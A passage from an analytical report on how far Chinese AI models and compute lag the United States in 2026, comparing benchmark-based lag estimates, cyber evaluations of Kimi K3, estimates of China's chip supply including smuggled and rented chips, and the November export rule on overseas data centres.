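A later measurement by Epoch AI, covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, found an average lag of only four months. It compares the best open-weight model with the best model of any kind, so it leaves out the models that Alibaba and others keep closed. The average gap was 8 index points. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the record score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points corresponds to about seven months, which is longer than the four-month lag Epoch reports.

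Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for a tie. Epoch re-estimates all the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and it counts an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. A model can therefore count as level when it is probably somewhat worse. If Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months. The remaining month probably comes from dividing the 8-point gap by an average speed of 14 points a year. The record rose much faster than that between October 2025 and April 2026, by more than 11 points, so the last 8 points took less time than usual.

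The measured lag depends heavily on the counting rule, even when two organisations agree about how capable a model is. Epoch later scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2, just below GPT-5, which is also where CAISI put it. Counting from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 gives a lag of eight and a half months. Under Epoch's one-point rule, the count starts on 7 October, when GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3, and the lag is six and a half months. But GPT-5 Pro's lead over V4 Pro is well within the margin of error. If that counts as a tie too, the count starts with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and the lag is five months.

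Arena's ratings work in a similar way, except that a model competes against another model instead of a task. Stanford HAI put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026, which at Arena's scores is about 39 points. By the same calculation that turned Anthropic's 54-point lead over Alibaba into 58 percent, people should prefer the stronger model's answer in about 56 percent of comparisons. (The two leads differ, presumably because they involve different Chinese models.)

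Bloomberg Intelligence also expresses the gap as a percentage. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a gap of 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that it had fallen to about 3 percent by early October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

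Such percentages depend heavily on the scale. On Epoch's index, the best Chinese model of July 2026 scored 157.3 and the best American one 162.5, a gap of 3.2 percent. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would become about 8 percent, though the models would be the same. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro was 37 percent behind GPT-5.5. A percentage makes more sense on a test where zero means no correct answers, but there the gap has to shrink as both sides approach full marks. Bloomberg Intelligence's series is better evidence of whether the gap is growing or shrinking than of how large it is.

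### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro has two lags

In DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind, though it also found it the most capable Chinese model it had tested and cheap to run for its ability. The scores from CAISI's nine tests explain the six-month difference.

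| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
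| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro is close to the American models on the six tests at the bottom and beats Opus 4.6 on four of them, but it is far behind on the three at the top. Two of those, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use tasks the public can't see.

Leaked tests would produce this pattern. The questions and answers from a published test spread online and can end up in training data, so a model may have partly memorised the answers. Developers can also raise scores without cheating by training their models on similar problems. Epoch AI writes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores.

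But the public tests in the table are also the easiest ones. When three models all score above 90 percent in mathematics, the test can't distinguish them, whether or not anyone has seen the questions. CAISI found a similar split in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93 percent on SMT 2025 against GPT-5's 92, but 40 percent on a hacking test called Cybench against GPT-5's 74. Part of the weakness may therefore be in long practical tasks, where a model has to use tools and recover from its own mistakes, and would show up on any test of that kind.

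Weighting adds to the effect. CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects, but it has three tests for mathematics and only one each for hacking and abstract reasoning. Of the nine tests, the three on which V4 Pro did worst carry half the total weight. Weighting all nine equally would produce a smaller gap, but it wouldn't necessarily be fairer, since mathematics would then count three times as much as hacking.

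CAISI is also a government body grading a rival country's products. It is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, and it put "Shortcomings and Risks" in the headline of its 2025 report on DeepSeek. In an online discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter said a less charitable reader would see American models winning on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter added that a Chinese government test might well reach the opposite conclusion.

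As precautions, CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty installation. Outsiders still can't check PortBench. Epoch, which isn't a government body and relies largely on public benchmarks, provides a better check than these precautions. It also put V4 Pro just below GPT-5, and its score should have been clearly higher if CAISI's private tests had tilted the result. The eight-month figure is high mainly because CAISI counts from GPT-5's release date.

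DeepSeek's figure of two months is less trustworthy, because a developer that chooses its tests after seeing the results can pick ones that make its model look good. American companies do the same in their announcements.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, one week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and about five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model to date. Axios published *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) two days later.

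K3's strong early results explain the excitement about it. It won Arena's web-development ranking and came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. It also tied with Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, which is useful for AI research. Moonshot published results for 35 tests, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

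In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that 24 of the 35 tests on Moonshot's list measured vision or work as an agent, meaning multi-step tasks with tools. None covered hacking, biology or very long texts, and the list included little serious mathematics. Epoch found that K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

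The choice of index again changed the lag, and it also changed the forecast. By scaling01's calculation, K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the weight, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate of Epoch's index. If past trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's. A trend line drawn through a few releases is weak evidence about 2027, but anyone who sees a chart with the lines crossing should check which index it uses.

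A week after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers hacking, a skill that Moonshot's list had left out. In one test, a model has to take over a simulated company network of about twenty machines, an attack that takes 32 steps. The testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven.

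The other test, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 achieved it on none. K3's overall score, which includes credit for partial progress, was 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2.

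The testers called these results preliminary, and the tests covered only hacking. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects what those models can do, not what an ordinary customer would get. Even so, test conditions are unlikely to explain a gap of 20 tasks to none. American companies block much hacking help in their public models, so Chinese developers would find this skill harder to copy through distillation (discussed in a later section).

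Epoch's later, fuller score for K3 was 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level on 5 March 2026, so K3 was four and a half months behind when it was released. K3 was the strongest Chinese model so far and a real advance, but it had caught up only in some kinds of coding.

### Token limits and models kept inside the labs

Testers limit how much text a model may produce, because long attempts cost money. CAISI allowed a million tokens for each PortBench and hacking task, and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified, with cheaper kinds of token counting for less. The joint test of K3 allowed 100 million tokens for each attack on the network. All models had the same limits, but a model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer hits the limit sooner. In scaling01's view, K3 reasons less efficiently than the American models, so a limit would hurt it more.

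Whether a strict token limit distorts the results depends on what the reader wants to know. A generous limit shows the most a model can do, while a strict one is closer to what a company can afford to offer millions of users. That constraint is tighter in a country short of chips. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably in part because of its token limits.

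Unreleased models distort the measured lag in the other direction. Epoch can only score a model that has public results on enough benchmarks, and it warns that leading American companies don't always release their strongest models. The clearest case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a restricted group on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's staff had had access to a version of it since 24 February. Scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored about 161 on Epoch's index, with a range of 158 to 166. The first publicly available American model at that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April. Anthropic's staff may therefore have had a model of that strength about two months before the public did.

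This evidence doesn't justify adding two months to every lag. The estimate of Mythos Preview's score is rough, and the version that staff used in February may have been weaker. Chinese companies also finish models before they release them, so the correction should count only the extra time that American companies wait. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing accounts for about a month of that. But the correction would grow if American companies never released their strongest models, and no public ranking would show the larger lag.

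### The gap in December 2026

In the autumn the American companies moved ahead again. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, where K3 had scored 32 percent in July.

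Updated versions followed in November, and two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top Epoch's index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models Hong tested, including these two, met Epoch's standard for an employee, so a model can top the index without yet being able to do a person's job. GPT-6.2 Astra also came first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with rivals, including new Chinese models, on GDPx's 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law.

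Chinese developers released less in the same months. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared in August with index scores of 156.4 and 155.2, both below K3's. In late November, 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026), a Chinese technology report, described a lull of more than three months in the country's large-model releases and attributed it to shortages of funding and compute. DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash in September, so the lull was mainly in flagship models.

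Z.ai ended it on 23 November with GLM-5.4, which can process images and, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), up to a million tokens at once. It has about 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says it performs like a model with two to three trillion. The Korean journalist 송 pointed out in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* (2026) that the company had given figures only for an experimental model with 30 billion parameters. A reviewer in 雷峰网's *实测GLM-5.4* preferred GLM-5.4's work to GPT-6.2 Astra's on a city night scene, the layout of a game's controls and some video effects. The reviewer judged these few visual coding tasks by taste, and K3 had excelled at the same kind of work. 快科技 had expected GLM-5.4 to improve clearly on its predecessor without passing the American flagship models.

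Epoch's dated scores show how long Chinese developers took to pass each American record. This is a stricter measure than the usual lag because it treats each record as a fixed target and counts the time until a Chinese developer beats it.

| American record and score | Released | First Chinese model above it | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 147.1 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 9.4 |
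| GPT-5, 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 5 March 2026 | None by mid-August | Over 5 |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of about two points either way, which could move any row by a month or more. Still, the lag fell from more than nine months to about five, so Chinese models did narrow the gap between early 2025 and July 2026. The last row may break this pattern, because if no Chinese model released since August has passed GPT-5.4 Pro, that record has now stood for nine months.

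The usual method also gives a current lag of nine months, since American models passed K3's level on 5 March. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) likewise described a gap of up to nine months. The gap is slightly smaller when measured in points. GPT-6 Astra was about 8 points ahead of K3, which equals seven months of progress at the usual rate, and the November models have since extended that lead. The lag also depends on K3's margin of error. If K3 is really as good as GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to pass it was GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and the lag is seven and a half months.

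Other estimates, including Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent, are much lower. China Daily quotes Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's institute for AI industry research, as saying that the gap had narrowed to two or three months, or about one generation of models. Timing explains some of the disagreement. The lag grows by a month every month between Chinese flagship releases, and a strong release cuts it immediately. By Epoch's method, it fell from seven months on 15 July 2026 to four and a half on 16 July, when K3 came out. China appeared to be catching up when measured in July and falling behind when measured in November.

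As of December 2026, the evidence best supports a lag of seven to nine months for publicly released models. The lag is shorter in web design and some other coding, and probably longer in hacking. A good independent result for GLM-5.4 or Z.ai's GLM-5.5 would lower the estimate. GLM-5.5 is a flagship with more than three trillion parameters, which 快科技 expects in December and thinks may match the leading foreign models at some tasks.

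## Counting the computing power Chinese developers can use

Lin told the Beijing panel that American compute might exceed China's "by one to two orders of magnitude" (ten to a hundred times), according to ChinaTalk's translation. By public counts, the gap between the two countries is near the bottom of that range or below it. The gap between individual companies, which the moderator had asked about, can be close to a hundredfold.

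### Converting chips to a common unit

The number of chips overstates China's computing power, because many of the chips Chinese developers own are weak. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of their computing power. Analysts therefore convert every chip to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its specified 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion. The H20 is rated at 296 trillion, so it counts as 0.15 H100e. A B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5.

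This unit measures capacity for training better than capacity for inference. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, equal to only 224,000 H100e. Measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more for inference, the same chips equal nearly 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many. A total in H100e therefore understates how many users those chips can serve. The total may also overstate what Chinese-made chips can do, because it relies on specifications that few outsiders have tested.

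### Four sources of chips

Chinese developers can use legally imported chips, smuggled chips, chips made in China, and chips in foreign data centres that they rent over the internet. The analyst Aqib Zakaria added up all four in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, mostly from data up to the end of 2025.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
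| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. It leaves out the H200s that arrived later in 2026, but those deliveries were small. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total.

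Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates start from known cases, and a single case can change them a great deal. After American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first starts from the known cases of diverted or missing chips, about 282,000 H100e, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a central estimate of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's unofficial market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives a central estimate of 700,000.

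A simplified version of the first method shows that much of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that the known cases represent. If half the chips in those cases reached China and the cases represent a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 564,000 H100e. If they represent only a tenth, the total is 1.4 million, and if they represent four-fifths, it is 176,000. Epoch AI's central guess of about a quarter draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but chip smuggling may be detected at a different rate.

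Trade records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* show that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e. That is a large amount for one route, though some of those chips may also appear in the known cases.

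Rented chips are the largest source and the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk estimated them by listing the known foreign sites that serve Chinese companies, including a large Oracle cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and adding an allowance for unknown ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is a limit on what is possible, and nobody has shown that Chinese companies rent close to that many. Cloud companies know who their customers are but don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies.

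Analysts also disagree about whether the rented chips are suitable for large training runs. They seem to be, because chips exchange data mainly with each other inside the data centre during training, and the engineers can be anywhere. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use them this way because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre. But practitioners at the July 2026 conference in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that training the most advanced Chinese models still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips, which developers reached through offshore partners. The rented chips are therefore probably worth more to Chinese developers than their share of total computing power suggests.

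The range for the total runs from roughly the sum of the four low ends to roughly the sum of the four high ends, so the total would reach either extreme only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to about 2.2 to 4 million H100e.

An estimate based on demand supports a figure of this size. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated, before seeing the chip count, how much compute China's AI industry needs, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Such a close match must be partly luck, and Corvino acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong.

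The other check is a speech by a Chinese official, who put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). If these are 16-bit operations, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million H100e in the first three rows of the table. If they are 8-bit operations, it equals only 0.8 million H100s.

### China's share of the world total

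Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 14 percent, mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, compared with about 25 percent for Google alone. That estimate covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei but excludes smuggled and rented ones. Using customs and production records to trace where chips ended up, Epoch AI estimates that China has about 10 percent of the compute added since 2022 and the United States has 72 percent. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, which includes rented chips, is 14 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide.

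The three estimates largely agree once they cover the same chips. In ChinaTalk's figures, legal imports and Huawei chips make up about 6 percent of the world total. The share rises to 9 percent with other Chinese-made chips and smuggled ones included, and to 14 percent when rented chips are added.

The American advantage also depends on whether compute is counted by location, ownership or use. The United States contains about seven times as much compute as China. The five largest American cloud companies alone own about fourteen times as much as all Chinese companies together. The advantage in use is at most six to one, because Americans can use no more than the 86 percent left after China's share. This range includes Lin's lowest figure, tenfold, but not a hundredfold gap between the two countries.

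These totals are already out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. A country has to add computing power as fast as the rest of the world to keep its share. The American share of newly added compute has been rising and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何.

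Spending plans suggest that the gap will last. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years and has since been spending faster than that. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, puts Alibaba's total investment in the year to March 2026 at 126 billion yuan, or about $19 billion, which is only about an eighth of the four American companies' average.

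### Clusters and companies

National totals are a poor guide to how large a model one developer can train, because a large training run needs many fast chips connected to each other. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. Its AI servers can draw up to 286 megawatts, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028. Chinese companies may have larger clusters abroad.

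The best figures for individual developers cover only American ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them were using at the end of 2025, including rented chips.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
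| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 31 percent of the world's stock. If China's leading developers had used the same share of the compute available to China, they would have had about 860,000 H100e. Split equally among five developers, that is about 170,000 each, a tenth of OpenAI's total. This is a rough guess, and ByteDance and Alibaba surely have more than an equal share while the startups have less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the startups MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

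The gap between companies would shrink if China concentrated its chips in one company. A company with half of the 2.8 million H100e would have had 1.4 million at the end of 2025, within the range for OpenAI. It would have had to take those chips from its Chinese competitors and from every other use of AI in the country.

### What Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, reportedly discussed the compute gap with investors in May 2026. Yicai, a Chinese financial news service, saw minutes of the meeting, which Zhang describes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. According to the minutes, Liang attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to compute, and DeepSeek had achieved results comparable to those of leading American companies with about a twentieth of their computing power.

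Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that the leaked minutes are genuine. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, write that Bloomberg has not verified a transcript that also spread online. People familiar with the matter told them that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports about his comments. This suggests that Liang did say something similar, but it doesn't make any particular figure more reliable.

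Accounts conflict on how far DeepSeek lags behind American models. Yicai's gives 12 to 18 months, while others give 6 to 12 months or about two years. They might refer to different things, such as released and unreleased American models, or some might be wrong. All of these figures are much longer than the two months that DeepSeek's published test results implied in April. CAISI's estimate of eight months fits only the range of 6 to 12 months.

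Some translations also misstate how much money DeepSeek raised. Its first round brought in more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), of which Liang contributed 20 billion.

The ratio of one to twenty does not match the chip counts. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. If these were H100s, OpenAI had 87 times as much compute at the end of 2025, and even SpaceXAI had 31 times as much. Most of DeepSeek's hardware had arrived in the previous two months, so it had developed its earlier models with less. Liang may have been comparing the compute used to train similar models rather than all the compute the companies had.

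| Comparison | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Compute located in each country, added since 2022 | 7 times |
| Five American cloud companies and all Chinese companies, by ownership | About 14 times |
| Lin's estimate of overall compute | 10 to 100 times |
| Liang's reported figure for DeepSeek and leading American companies | 20 times |
| Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined | Over 10 times |
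| OpenAI at the end of 2025 and DeepSeek in mid-2026 | 87 times |

Liang also reportedly said that the largest models now had about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions in China's most advanced ones. American companies keep these numbers secret, so outsiders can't check the claim. He added that DeepSeek could not afford to train such a model even if it spent all its new money on compute.

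Training 800 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, at the rule-of-thumb rate of six operations per active parameter per token. That would take 20,000 H100s about 140 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. DeepSeek could therefore just manage the final run if it used its chips for nothing else during that time. But developers also need compute for experiments to decide what to train, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more compute for research and experiments in 2024 than for its final training runs.

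Liang was asking investors for money to buy compute, so he had a reason to stress it. He had less reason to exaggerate how far behind his company was. If the minutes are genuine, the long lag is therefore more credible than his explanation for it.

### How much is left for research

A company's total compute matters less to its next model than the part it can spare for research. Lin said that meeting delivery requirements took "the vast majority" of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI and other American companies could use far more for research. He was broadly right about OpenAI, which used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the rest for inference, according to Epoch AI.

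An American developer with 1 million H100e has ten times the computing power of a Chinese developer with 100,000. Its advantage in research and training is that tenfold gap multiplied by the share of compute it spends on them, say half, and divided by the Chinese developer's share.

| Chinese developer's research share | Compute for research (H100e) | American advantage in research |
|---|---|---|
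| 80 percent | 80,000 | 6 times |
| 50 percent | 50,000 | 10 times |
| 20 percent | 20,000 | 25 times |
| 10 percent | 10,000 | 50 times |

If "the vast majority" means 80 to 90 percent, a tenfold gap in chips becomes a 25- to 50-fold gap in computing power for research. Lin's estimate of ten to a hundred times is then reasonable for research computing, which matters most to who leads next, but too high for the two countries' total computing power.

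By the same calculation, a Chinese company that gave 80 percent of its compute to research would shrink the gap to about six times. DeepSeek comes closest to this approach. Its managers have told potential investors that research will take priority over short-term commercialisation, according to Fan and Li. But a company that turns customers away needs investors who will wait for revenue. Most Chinese developers depend on those customers, whose demand for compute is growing. *China's AI industry is moving from models to agents* (Stan, 2026) cites a China Telecom report that forecasts inference will make up 80 percent of China's compute market by 2029.

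The kind of chip also affects the trade-off. A company that has many H20s can use them to serve customers and keep its stronger chips for training.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, American export controls did little to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they could not import. In May, Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the cloud "a largely unregulated channel" and cited INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that was using about 2,300 advanced chips remotely. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then issued a rule, effective 19 November, against this kind of access. BIS (2026) said the rule would keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls.

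The rule applies to the supply of chips, not the rental contract itself. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts too.

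"Significant" means a combined performance score above 12 million, on the same scale that the 2022 rule used for single chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. For the newer B200, it is about 330. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be about three times the limit even if they were all H100s.

Linked data centres count together towards the limit, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting one customer's work among them. A data centre that bought chips for other customers also needs a licence before it reassigns those chips to Chinese customers above the limit. Providers that were already over the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

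The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have American headquarters. The Southeast Asian requirements matter most, because ChinaTalk attributes the largest part of China's rented compute to projects in that region. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all have such projects there.

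If Chinese developers lost all their rented chips, ChinaTalk's total would fall by more than a third, from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e. The loss for training would be greater, because the rented clusters contain many of the newest chips. But a complete loss is unlikely. The government may grant licences, and it is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Companies could also still rent chips in small numbers. Renting 700 H100s in each of twenty separate data centres would give a company 14,000 chips for inference and experiments, though it could not easily combine them for one large training run.

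The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so such a loss might delay Kimi K4 to mid-2027.

Such a delay would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were 4.5 months behind on release, as K3 was. With a release every six months, Moonshot's lag would grow from 4.5 to 10.5 months before each new model and average 7.5. With a release every twelve months, it would grow to 16.5 months and average 10.5. China's overall lag would grow less if other Chinese developers released strong models in between.

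Graylin had taken a calmer view of the shortage after visiting Shanghai for the Asia Society in July. Writing with colleagues, he calls compute scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis". He says Chinese labs still want better chips but have reorganised their work around the shortage, and concludes that tightening the controls further would achieve less than before.

That view fits the strong models Chinese developers released in the summer, but it may not hold under the November rule, which targets offshore training, one of the main ways developers had managed the shortage. The other adaptations in the Asia Society account, linking weaker Chinese chips into large systems and using more efficient algorithms, don't depend on foreign data centres.

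## Estimating how many AI chips China can make and power

Chinese-made chips supplied about a third of the computing power available to Chinese developers at the end of 2025. Most of them are Huawei's Ascend chips. Domestic chips matter more now that Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 and the November rule threatens access to rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 Ascend production will provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will ship.

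A chip factory's output is the product of four numbers:

computing power = wafers × chips per wafer × share that work × performance per chip

A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many chips at once. The formula assumes that the factory has everything else a finished chip needs. In 2026 Huawei does not have enough memory, so the formula gives an upper limit well above what the company actually makes.

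### Lithography

The finer the lines a lithography machine can print, the more transistors fit in the same area. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and export controls keep them out of China. Chinese factories therefore use the previous kind, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, a market ASML also dominates. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), DUV machines print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure, and factories can reach the 7-nanometre class by printing a layer in several exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

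SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's chips this way. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

China has begun to make its own DUV machines. A state-backed company in Shanghai was due to deliver the first ones in 2026 to SMIC and two other chipmakers. A month before that news, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. The forecast may still be right. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese target is five machines a year, while ASML makes 130. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li,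 2026) also describes a move towards limited commercial use. Imported parts are another weakness. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leading Chinese machine uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML.

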